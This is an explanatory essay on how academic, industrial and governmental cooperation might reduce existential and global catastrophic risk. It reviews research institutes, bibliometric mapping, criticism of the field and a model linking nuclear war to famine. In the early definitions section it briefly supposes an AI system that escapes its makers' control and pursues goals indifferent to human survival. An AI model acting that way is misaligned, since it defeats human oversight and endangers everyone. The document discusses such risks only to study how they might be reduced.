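# Reducing existential risk from technology through cooperation among academia, industry and government

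## What existential risk is and what cooperation would have to change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, from which recovery may still be possible. Since 1945, scientists, companies and governments have repeatedly tried to work together to reduce dangers of this size, first over nuclear weapons and later over ozone-depleting chemicals, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). People who study these efforts disagree about how much the work has achieved beyond producing papers and meetings.

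### The two kinds of risk

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, trace the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and "global catastrophic risk" to a book he co-edited in 2008. The two terms differ in the prospect of recovery. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, describe an existential catastrophe as one that curtails the possibility of recovery and future development.

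Nuclear war is the standard example of a global catastrophe. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sunlight for years and ruin harvests, which scientists call nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people this way. Another team of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even the worse case would probably leave survivors. The usual example of an existential risk is an AI system that plans better than any human, escapes its makers' control and pursues goals to which human survival is irrelevant.

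The threshold for a "global catastrophe" is a matter of choice. Bostrom and a co-editor proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a charity, sets it at 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of humanity, so it counts as a global catastrophe under Bostrom's threshold but not the foundation's.

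Definitions of existential risk vary too. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) confines the term to outcomes that would cause human extinction. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would therefore fall outside the American legal definition, though many researchers would include it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys a further disagreement among philosophers about whether to classify an event by what actually follows it or by what it does to humanity's prospects at the time. If a collapse left humanity a one-in-a-hundred chance of recovery and humanity then recovered, the collapse would count as an existential catastrophe only on the second approach.

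### The technologies people worry about

Nature can also destroy a species, but rarely does so quickly. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the human genus has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. A critic of that figure points out that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that small bands of early humans were not. Humanity has no such long record of surviving technologies invented within a lifetime, and three of these come up repeatedly.

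Nuclear weapons are the oldest existential risk from technology. The world's stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and had fallen to about 12,500 by 2023, nearly 90% of them American or Russian.

Biologists may become able to engineer a virus that spreads or kills more effectively than anything in nature. As the necessary skill and equipment get cheaper, a small group could eventually make one. Another possible danger is "mirror bacteria", cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them, arguing that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to stop the bacteria.

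ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways advanced AI could lead to disaster. Armies could use it to fight more destructive wars, it could advance other dangerous sciences faster than anyone can govern them, or its makers could lose control of it. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, found that 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many leaders in the field think such outcomes are highly unlikely. Both sides rely on judgement because there is no record of comparable extinctions from which to estimate the odds.

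These dangers overlap. An AI system that helps a biologist design a vaccine might help another design a pathogen, and a war would leave governments with less capacity to contain an epidemic. Someone who knows only one of the technologies can easily miss how the dangers combine.

### Disciplines and sectors

Estimating how many people a nuclear war would starve requires several kinds of expertise. Weapons specialists know what would burn, atmospheric scientists can estimate where the smoke would go, agronomists know how wheat grows with less sunlight, and economists can say who could still afford food. If each group writes its own chapter, the research is multidisciplinary. It becomes interdisciplinary when the groups build on each other's results, so that the smoke estimate feeds the climate model, the climate model feeds the crop model, and an error at one end means everyone has to revise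 their work.

*The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, makes much the same distinction. In multidisciplinary work each discipline makes a separate contribution, while in interdisciplinary work researchers blend or juxtapose concepts from several disciplines. The report adds that researchers often use the words interchangeably, and that this confusion can affect who gets funding. An earlier National Academies report, *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), reserves the term "interdisciplinary" for work that integrates the methods, data or theories of two or more fields, either to advance basic understanding or to solve problems too large for one field. Under either definition, employing a philosopher, a virologist and a lawyer does not by itself make an institute's research interdisciplinary.

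Cooperation between sectors is a separate matter from cooperation between disciplines, and each of the three sectors holds something that the others lack.

Academia has varied expertise and some independence. A professor with a permanent post can publish a finding that embarrasses a company or a ministry. But universities are divided into departments, and their hiring and promotion customs tend to discourage work across them.

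Industry has the technology and the data on how it behaves. Outsiders often see only what a company chooses to show them. Companies, like government laboratories, also have the practical advantage of organising research around a problem and reorganising when the problem changes, as the National Academies noted in 2005.

Government has money and the power to compel. It can license, inspect, tax, prohibit and sign treaties. It can also be the source of the danger, since states own the nuclear weapons and several leading states have run large biological weapons programmes. Charities and campaign groups are outside all three sectors, but they fund much of the work.

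### The forms that cooperation takes

Convening, or bringing people into one room, requires the least of participants. The first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk gathered researchers from many fields, and two charities, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, helped fund it. Many of the papers then appeared in a special issue of *Futures* introduced by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Around the same time, several universities and charities founded permanent research centres on these risks.

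Joint research goes further, because people from different sectors have to produce one result together. For example, a company might supply data that a university team analyses. Funding can involve shared work, but a government, charity or company may also simply pay for research and wait for the report.

A company gives up more when it allows access for testing, because outsiders can then examine its product or plant, ideally before anything goes on sale, and they may find problems. Shared standards commit rival companies or laboratories to the same precautions. If no law enforces such a commitment, it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it risks little more than its reputation.

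The last form is formal advice to governments, legislatures and the bodies that run treaties. In a paper in *Futures*, Crowley, Shang and Dando describe work on how advances in neuroscience might lead to new incapacitating chemicals, and on what that means for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Governments also organise advice for themselves. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to help coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years. The law lists sixteen groups of federal officials to consult, from the Treasury to NASA. A university or company could join only through the final entry on the list, "other stakeholders".

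### From knowledge to a smaller danger

None of these activities lowers a risk by taking place. For cooperation to make the world safer, four things have to happen in order:

1. The cooperation yields knowledge that the participants would otherwise have lacked.
2. The knowledge reaches someone who can act on it, such as a minister, a chief executive or the head of a laboratory.
3. That person acts differently because of it.
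4. The act lowers the danger, so that the catastrophe becomes less probable or less severe.

If each of the chain's four links held half the time, independently of the others, one effort in sixteen would get to the end. These odds are hypothetical, but researchers have measured something close to the middle of the chain in ordinary policy research. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) surveyed 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities about what had become of their work over the previous five years. It divided the use of research into six stages: researchers pass their results on to practitioners, who read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a decision, and apply them. About 29 percent of the scholars never reached the first stage, and 33 percent reached the last.

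That top figure is probably too high, because the scholars were reporting on their own success and "sometimes" counted as a yes. It also doesn't cover the fourth link, since a practitioner can apply a finding without helping anyone.

Researchers were more likely to pass on their results, and users to understand them, when the two groups had personal contacts, joint committees or similar ties. Landry and colleagues found no such association on the higher rungs. How receptive users were to research mattered on every rung except the last. The survey covered sociologists and economists in the 1990s, who differ greatly from virologists or AI engineers, and it shows association rather than cause. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt plans that consist mainly of introducing scientists to officials. An introduction provides the second link, but the third seems to depend more on whether the official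 is inclined to listen.

A British case shows that evidence for one of those two links need not be evidence for the other. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan proposed a cross-party parliamentary group to represent the interests of future generations, and launched it in January 2018. Their ideas had plainly reached people who could act, but the group's existence does not show whether any member of parliament then voted differently.

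The fourth link can fail even after large-scale government action, because an action may make a catastrophe less likely while leaving its severity almost unchanged. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80 percent since its peak, and the cuts may well have made an accident or a theft less likely. Yet the higher of the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for a war between the two largest nuclear powers is still more than 5 billion deaths. If that estimate is right, the worst outcome remains about as bad as a global catastrophe can be.

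An act can also reduce existential risk by preventing a catastrophe, improving the response once one begins, or making societies resilient enough to survive it. A food reserve, for example, would not prevent a nuclear war, but it might save many people after one. Jehn and colleagues describe a similar division, which some researchers borrow from the study of natural disasters: the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the response.

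The counterfactual effect of cooperation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its manual for evaluating policies, treats this comparison as the way to establish a policy's additional impact. It separates process evaluation, which examines how people carried out a policy and what worked well, from impact evaluation, which examines the changes the policy caused. A list of workshops held and papers published can at most contribute to a process evaluation.

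Suppose that twelve laboratories store a dangerous virus, and a group of academics and company scientists writes a stricter standard for storing it. A year later all twelve follow the standard, but eight had already ordered the new equipment because their insurers insisted on it. The group's counterfactual effect is therefore four laboratories, and crediting it with all twelve would overstate that effect threefold. Suppose also that a competent biologist can rebuild the virus from a genetic sequence on the internet. The chance of an accidental leak has then gone down a little, but the chance of a deliberate attack has hardly changed. If the group set out to reduce the risk of an attack, it failed, even though it produced knowledge, got that knowledge to the right people and changed practice at four laboratories.

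By the same comparison, an effort that looks like a failure may be a real achievement if it held a danger constant for twenty years when it would otherwise have doubled. This is hard to establish, however. Officials evaluating a job-training scheme can compare people who took part with people who did not, but an effort to protect all of humanity has no such comparison group.

Supporters of cooperation argue that no single discipline or sector has enough knowledge and power to reduce existential risk alone. Some critics reply that companies steer the work towards their own interests once they become partners, until the people who study or regulate an industry end up serving it, a problem known as capture. Others think that commercial incentives and state power decide the outcome, whatever the experts do.

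## The research centres built to combine disciplines and sectors

Since 2005, philosophers, scientists and a few entrepreneurs have founded a handful of small institutes to study existential risk, most in Britain or the United States. All of them combine disciplines, but their ties to companies and governments vary much more.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with funding for three years, and it lasted nineteen. According to its closing statement, the institute brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures.

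At first the main pressure was money. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it began with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes studied less relevant subjects to pay the bills. He estimates that up to 2016 about 60 percent of its funding came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin financed to work across faculties. Private donors and Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), each gave another 20 percent.

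Much of the research was theoretical. Two of the institute's members and a mathematical biologist estimated the natural extinction rate and used the result to argue that humanity's own technology is the larger danger. Another paper, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, dealt with very small probabilities. If physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, then the chance of a mistake is a million times larger than the calculated risk, and the calculation is much less reassuring than it seems.

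Amlin's money paid for what Sandberg believes was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. Insurers share the same few mathematical models of catastrophe losses, so an error in one model could hurt all of them at once. The company wanted to know whether this might cause a crisis like that of 2007–8. The partners studied the biases involved and in 2015 produced a scoring system for the risk. This was a real problem for the company, but a financial one, far less severe than extinction. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and another Oxford group later took it over.

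The institute had plenty of money after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter about three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given up to 2016. The institute grew to about 40 staff. But much of the grant went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new appointments and then, in 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

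Sandberg blames the closure largely on bureaucracy. It took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. It was also nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher from a discipline other than philosophy. He concedes that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged several messages to colleagues, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Sandberg is an insider, and the faculty might well describe events differently, but his account fits the wider tendency of university departments to discourage work that crosses departmental boundaries.

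The institute's ideas reached people who could act on them. At least eight of its researchers spoke to the British parliament, the prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations, and in 2020 a forecasting project supplied analysis of the Covid-19 pandemic to officials of several governments. Sandberg's history contains much less about what those officials then did differently. The institute's most durable product may be other organisations. Its AI governance team, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

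### Three other institutes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is an American think tank that Seth Baum, a geographer by training, and Tony Barrett, a risk analyst, founded in 2011. It is not part of a university. Baum often studies how dangers combine. One paper examines what would happen if a war or epidemic stopped a programme of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Temperatures would rise quickly, and a damaged society would face a second catastrophe. In their 2025 review of the field, Jehn and colleagues still listed the institute among the field's key institutions and found that Baum was one of the field's two most prolific authors.

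The Future of Life Institute is a charity that campaigns, gives grants and holds conferences. Its five founders in 2014 included the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Elon Musk gave it 10 million dollars in 2015. A gift of cryptocurrency from the programmer Vitalik Buterin later made it far richer than any of the university centres, with about 666 million dollars in 2021.

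The Future of Life Institute's conferences have brought academic and industrial AI researchers together since 2015, and thousands of people signed an open letter from the first one. Its 2023 letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems for six months, but the leading companies did not. It also lobbied for the European Union's AI law to cover general-purpose systems, which it now does, though other groups wanted the same thing. A declaration it organised in March 2026, calling for humans to stay in charge of AI, had more than a million signatures by September.

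The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists there study AI with partners at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. In 2019 the centre ran a contest in which AI programs attempted tests that researchers normally give to animals. Rachel Adams and Stephen Cave lead it in 2026, the year its founding grant was due to run out.

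These organisations share people and money. Tallinn helped found both the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Oxford's researchers received 1.8 million of the roughly 7 million dollars in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. More than one centre can therefore claim the same work, and adding up their claimed effects would count some of them twice. For example, Oxford's institute lists *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) among its key papers, and Cambridge attributes it to its own centre's methods.

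### Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an appeal to donors, describes the centre as "a joint initiative between a philosopher, a scientist, and a software entrepreneur". The three founders were Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn. They began in 2012, but the first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, and the centre then grew to a full-time team of fourteen. Its staff work on biological, environmental and AI risks, and on managing extreme technological risk in general.

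In 2023 Cambridge made the centre part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside the Leverhulme centre and another AI centre. The institute spans the arts and the sciences, which may spare the centre the trouble that Oxford's researchers had inside a single faculty. The centre still depends on outside money for key posts. A million-dollar grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for a five-year director's post, according to the charity's grant notice, *University of Cambridge*. Matthew Connelly, a historian, took up the post in July 2023. By March 2025 the director was S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who specialises in nuclear war and security, climate change and AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae*.

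The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk links sectors mainly through workshops. According to its *About us* page, it has held more than thirty, where academics met officials and people from industry to discuss subjects such as the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Some of these workshops used structured expert elicitation, which combines expert judgements while limiting individual bias and group pressure. Typically, the experts score a list of issues privately, discuss the results and then score again. In 2017 thirty European and American experts chose twenty emerging issues in biological engineering. The centre's researchers presented the list to the states that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and a year later to the scientific advisers of the organisation that polices chemical weapons.

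The centre also advises legislators. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues answered a parliamentary committee's question about what people understand by "extreme risk". The centre offers students a degree course, and in May 2026 it added an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons, written with colleagues in Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae says that a generation of arms-control experts has died, and that citizens who understand the weapons can demand action from their representatives. Educating citizens is a less direct way to make the world safer than advising a minister, because the citizens must then persuade the minister.

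The fullest claims for the centre's influence come from *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the exercise in which British funding bodies assess university research. UKRI (2023), the national research funder, defines impact as an effect on, change or benefit to the economy, society, public policy or several other things beyond academia, so a new policy counts whether or not it makes anyone safer. The University of Birmingham's *REF impact case studies* (2024) adds that universities wrote the studies themselves and that nobody publishes the scores of individual ones. Since the results affect public funding, universities have little reason to understate their impact. The exercise is also poorly suited to a centre that combines disciplines. Cambridge submitted the case study under philosophy, although the staff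 named in it include an economist.

A shorter version, the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, lists the main effects. These occur at different stages between gaining knowledge and reducing the danger.

| Effect the university claims | How far it reaches | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to existential risk from governments and AI companies | People who can act heard the ideas | Whether they would have paid attention anyway as the technology advanced |
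| A parliamentary group on future generations | Members of parliament heard the ideas | Whether the group changed any decision |
| A campaign for a Future Generations Bill | Campaigners took up the ideas and pressed people who can act | Whether a law would follow, and whether it would reduce any catastrophic risk |
| New measures by governments and companies to reduce existential risk | People acted differently | Which measures, and what they did to the danger |
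| New international norms on publishing AI research and assessing risk | People acted differently, if the claim is right | Who held back which results, and because of whom |

Reducing the risk of extinction and collapse is the centre's first stated aim, but Cambridge does not claim that any catastrophe has become less likely. The centre's share of the credit for the parliamentary group is also open to argument, since the university says the centre's team created it, while others say the centre helped to establish it.

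The centre also says that workshops it helped organise at the Vatican contributed to Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change. The encyclical appeared in June 2015, three months before the centre's first postdoctoral researchers started work. Any influence the workshops had came from senior figures such as Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta, who already had standing at the Vatican and might well have held the meetings without a new centre in Cambridge. The case suggests that such a centre can draw on its founders' standing, but it is weak evidence for what the centre's interdisciplinary research adds.

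### How the field looks in its publications

Jehn and colleagues set out to map all the research that uses the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents. Software then grouped the documents by their references: two papers that cite many of the same works count as similar. The team discarded documents with little or no such connection to the rest, read titles and abstracts, and voted out groups that used the words in another sense, such as a patient's "existential risk" from an illness. That left 1,105 documents, most of them in ten clusters:

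- the field's foundations
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limits)
- resilience and food security
- risk management
- reasoning about risk
- emerging biotechnologies

Output grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention the risks only in passing, but a separate collection that researchers checked by hand shows the same trend. The exception was 2020, when papers on pandemics increased but the total fell, probably because people dropped other subjects to work on Covid-19.

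The field is narrow in several respects. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom wrote about 60 percent of the publications. About three quarters of the authors are men, judging by first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. A small group wrote most of the papers in the foundations and food-security clusters. Around a quarter of each year's publications are about AI.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though the field grew partly out of concern about nuclear weapons. The search terms partly explain this. Scientists had studied nuclear war for decades before anyone coined those terms, and they seldom use them. Still, the result means that these scientists and existential risk researchers rarely build on the same literature. Jehn and colleagues cite Boyd and Wilson's study of the United Nations' digital library, in which 69 percent of mentions of existential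 hazards concerned nuclear war. Diplomats will find comparatively little help in the new field with the danger they discuss most.

Jehn and colleagues take the overlap in references between clusters as a sign that the field is interdisciplinary. Interdisciplinary work requires groups to build on each other's results, though, and the overlap shows only that they read some of the same works, often for a definition. The food-security cluster comes closer to interdisciplinary work than most, since its authors draw on several fields to work out how people could eat if a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war dimmed the sunlight.

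According to the review, many countries leave this work out of their national risk assessments. Global catastrophes rarely seem urgent beside everyday business, and the charts officials use to compare risks can make them look little worse than local disasters. Most agencies deal with one hazard each, so nobody is responsible for catastrophes as a class. Countries outside the main research centres also have few experts.

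Governments have sometimes taken up existential risk. A 2022 American law led the research organisation RAND to produce an assessment in 2024 that covered AI, asteroids, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The same year, the United Nations' Pact for the Future mentioned existential risks by name, though most of its proposals are still at the planning stage. Neither document shows which research centre, if any, led governments to take up the subject. Jehn and colleagues want the field to copy climate science, whose regular international assessments set out what researchers agree on and give governments something definite to use.

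### The dispute over a narrow field

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for their purpose and might do harm. They called its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will transform humanity with an ethics that gives enormous weight to people who might live in the far future. They argued that few people hold these views, yet the field's basic concepts rely on them. Defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of humanity's "potential", for example, requires someone to decide what that potential is. On Bostrom's understanding, a peaceful and healthy civilisation that never settled space could count as a catastrophe.

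Their worry about harmful advice follows from this. If the future contains vastly more people than the present, a small reduction in the chance of extinction can seem to justify almost any sacrifice today. Bostrom argued in a 2019 paper that some future technology might let small groups devastate civilisation unless the world coordinated to prevent it, and he examined constant surveillance of everyone as one possible safeguard. A government could use such an argument to take emergency powers and keep them, and a permanent dictatorship is one of the outcomes the field exists to prevent. Schuster and Woods, writing in 2021, also found the field too open to authoritarian solutions and too reliant on technical fixes.

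Cremer and Kemp proposed separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of why extinction would be bad, bringing in a wider range of researchers, and making the field's policy recommendations more democratic. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, are one way to do the last of these.

The bibliometric review supports the part of the charge about who does the research. Kemp is one of its nine authors, but the counts by country and author do not depend on his opinions. The review also attributes the transhumanism cluster partly to early researchers' direct connections with that movement, including Bostrom's. Counts of authors and countries cannot show what researchers believe, however. The same data show that foundational and governance papers dominated before 2010, and that the field now also includes work on food supplies, pandemics and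 climate. The charge therefore probably fits the field's early years better than its present.

Some of the field's own work also answers the criticism that its advice depends on unusual ethical views. Baum argued in 2015 that concern for people in the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophes, and that only some require concern for the far future. A government can support safer laboratories, for example, without accepting any theory about the far future. Baum's argument supports ordinary precautions more than the extreme measures that trouble Cremer and Kemp, which are the most likely to need a far-future justification.

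Sandberg's history contains a different defence, of the small, like-minded group itself. He says that people once openly mocked many of the subjects the institute took up, and that it could pursue them because it looked for rare people, ignored academic fashion and kept outside pressures away. His best example is AI, which Bostrom's group made a major focus around 2010, when a broad panel of citizens or professors would probably not have chosen it.

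That is a good argument for letting some researchers choose odd questions, but not for letting them decide what governments should do about the answers, where Cremer and Kemp most want wider participation. Isolation also harmed the institute itself. Sandberg lists neglect of its relations with the rest of the university among its failures, and it could not stay open after the faculty turned against it, even with £13.3 million in funding.

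## The case for combining disciplines and sectors

Advocates of cooperation make four independent arguments. Two are about knowledge: catastrophes span several disciplines, and studying rare events calls for methods borrowed from other fields and bolder research than universities usually reward. The other two are about action: no sector has the resources to reduce these risks alone, and safeguards cost less when developers build them in early.

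### Catastrophes run through several systems

An asteroid on its way to Earth is a matter for astronomers and for the engineers who might deflect it. If it hits, atmospheric scientists can estimate how long the dust would block sunlight, and agronomists how much food would still grow. Avin, Wintle and colleagues use this example in a 2018 paper that Beard and Hobson (2024) reprint in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. They describe every global catastrophe by three components:

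- A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the cells of the body to ecosystems, food supply and health care.
- A spread mechanism carries the damage around the world. Winds and ocean currents can do this, and so can airports, computer networks and anything that copies itself, such as a virus.
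- A failure of prevention or mitigation allows the damage to happen. Individuals may misjudge a risk, an institution may have bad incentives, or states may not cooperate.

Researchers compared eight catastrophes on a grid, marking which critical systems each would damage and how the damage would spread. An asteroid strike, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help with all three. Someone who studied only asteroids might not notice this. Officials could also use the grid to decide which experts to call when a new danger appears. The researchers left failures of prevention out of the grid because including them would multiply the cases. For example, a pandemic that begins because a government neglected veterinary checks needs a different remedy from one that starts with a laboratory leak,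 even if both do the same damage.

In another paper in the anthology, Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that researchers pay too much attention to hazards, the outside sources of harm. The damage also depends on vulnerability, the weaknesses within human societies, and on exposure, the points where a hazard meets a weakness. Other researchers add response, which is what people do about the danger. In a nuclear war, the soot is a hazard and the farmland beneath it is exposed. A country that relies on imported grain is vulnerable, and a ban on grain exports is a response that could make its shortage worse.

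The argument for combining disciplines is that a global catastrophe passes through several systems, and each discipline has methods for only one or two of them. If both premises are true, anyone who relies on a single discipline will misjudge the danger. Nuclear war is a good test of this argument because researchers have quantified most of the links between these systems.

### From nuclear war to famine

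In 2022, climate, crop and fishery modellers combined their models and estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. They ran the cooling from a climate model through a crop model and a fishery model, then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once people had eaten their stored food.

| Link | Main expertise | Figure for the largest war | Where the figure came from |
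|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Military and intelligence analysts | 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each | Assumption |
| Fires and soot | Fire scientists and engineers | 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere | Assumption, from earlier work |
| Cooling | Climate scientists | Air over farmland up to 14.8°C colder | Climate model |
| Crop loss | Agronomists | About 90 percent fewer calories from the main crops in years three and four | Crop model |
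| Trade and use of food | Economists | No international food trade; people eat half of the grain that livestock would have eaten | Assumption |
| Hunger | Nutritionists | 5.3 billion people without food by the end of the second year | Calculation from the other links |

To calculate the last figure, the team assumed that as many people as possible in each country would get 1,911 kilocalories a day and that everyone else would get no food. The countries in the study had a combined population of 6.7 billion in 2010.

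Leaving out a discipline can greatly change an estimate of deaths from nuclear war. A weapons specialist who counts only the people killed directly by the bombs gets 360 million deaths, about one fifteenth of the final figure. Climate scientists also need the weapons specialist, because the power of the weapons affects how many people go without food. If India and Pakistan used 250 weapons on cities, raising the power of each from 15 to 100 kilotons would increase that number from 926 million to 2.1 billion.

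Fire scientists matter because soot has a lasting effect only if it rises above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, predicted that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would have modest, regional effects on the climate, while other groups predicted years of global cooling and mass famine. According to the online article *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, the predictions differ mainly because the groups made different assumptions about how the fires burn and how high the smoke rises.

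The 2022 team had no economist's model of trade, so it assumed that trade would stop. Under that assumption, 255 million people would be without food in the smallest war it studied, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. If the world shared its food equally instead, there would be enough for everyone. The cooling causes only part of the shortage, since stopping trade would leave about 5 percent of people without enough food even with no war and normal harvests.

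The food supply also depends on how farmers use their grain. After a war in which India and Pakistan used 250 of the smaller weapons, Americans would have 46 percent less food if farmers kept feeding animals as usual, but almost as much as before the war if people ate half of the grain normally fed to animals.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, provides a partial check. The study committee's members came from a wide variety of disciplines, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). They followed much the same path as the table, leaving out radioactive fallout. They concluded that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about which weapons a country would use, how modern cities would burn, and how people and markets would react.

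The committee did no modelling and estimated no death toll, so its study neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 5.3 billion. However, that figure is for a larger war than any the committee described. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the table, partly because the committee expects states to hold about half of their weapons in reserve.

The National Academies also warn that uncertainty accumulates along the path. If five estimates were multiplied together and each was off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 32. Adding disciplines to a team makes its analysis more complete, but not necessarily more precise.

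The example is good evidence that the problem needs several disciplines, but weaker evidence that they have to work together. The argument needs most support on this second point. A fire scientist can give a climate modeller an estimate of the soot and go back to other work. The committee's main proposal is similar, with groups of modellers comparing their results at each stage and passing the highest and lowest plausible values to the next group. Closer collaboration becomes necessary when a later stage changes an earlier one. For example, farmers who could no longer buy fuel or fertiliser would harvest less than a crop model predicts from the weather alone, an effect the 2022 team left out.

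### Events without precedent

Insurers can price fire cover because houses burn down every day, which gives them records to work from, but nobody has comparable records for an engineered pandemic. Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, argues in an essay in Beard and Hobson that this lack of records changes the kind of science people need.

Currie describes three difficulties in studying existential risks. The events have few or no precedents. They involve systems that outside shocks can disturb and whose parts affect one another, so researchers cannot study the parts one at a time. An extreme solar flare, for instance, would knock out all satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer, with further effects on trade, health and politics that no single discipline could trace. Finally, researchers do not know which dangers they have overlooked.

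Researchers who study existential risk have to borrow methods from other fields. Palaeontologists also study one-off events, and they do it by building scenarios, looking for connections between them and finding parts they can test. Conservation biologists often have to advise on saving a species before they are satisfied with the evidence. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to urban planners' methods of combining expert forecasts, and to games as a way of discussing risks.

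Borrowing is easier for researchers who are willing to consider ideas far from their own. Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which stay close to ideas a researcher already thinks likely, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, a cold searcher says 9, while a hot searcher is more willing to try another rule, even one that has failed before. Currie calls a scientific community creative if its members, taken together, are likely to explore a wide range of ideas. The individual members don't have to be bold, because a virologist and an economist who both search cautiously still start from different places and so cover more ground than two virologists would.

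Currie, building on work by fellow philosopher Kyle Stanford, argues that universities mostly reward cold searches. Scientists depend on their peers for jobs, publication and, since the Second World War, most of their grants. Funders usually want clear goals in advance, which makes open-ended work hard to propose. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of junior staff. Only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so junior staff have little room for error. Interdisciplinary work often appears in less prestigious journals. Some subjects are also what the philosopher Huw Price calls "reputation traps", because merely taking them seriously can damage a respected scientist's standing.

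Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives lead people towards the results that society wants, given the problem and the evidence available. Cautious, "cold" searches may be best for most problems, but he considers existential risk an exception. He mentions American grants for exploratory research and the journal *PLOS ONE*, which publishes any result its reviewers consider methodologically sound, as possible models for reform. He leaves the choice of remedies to later work.

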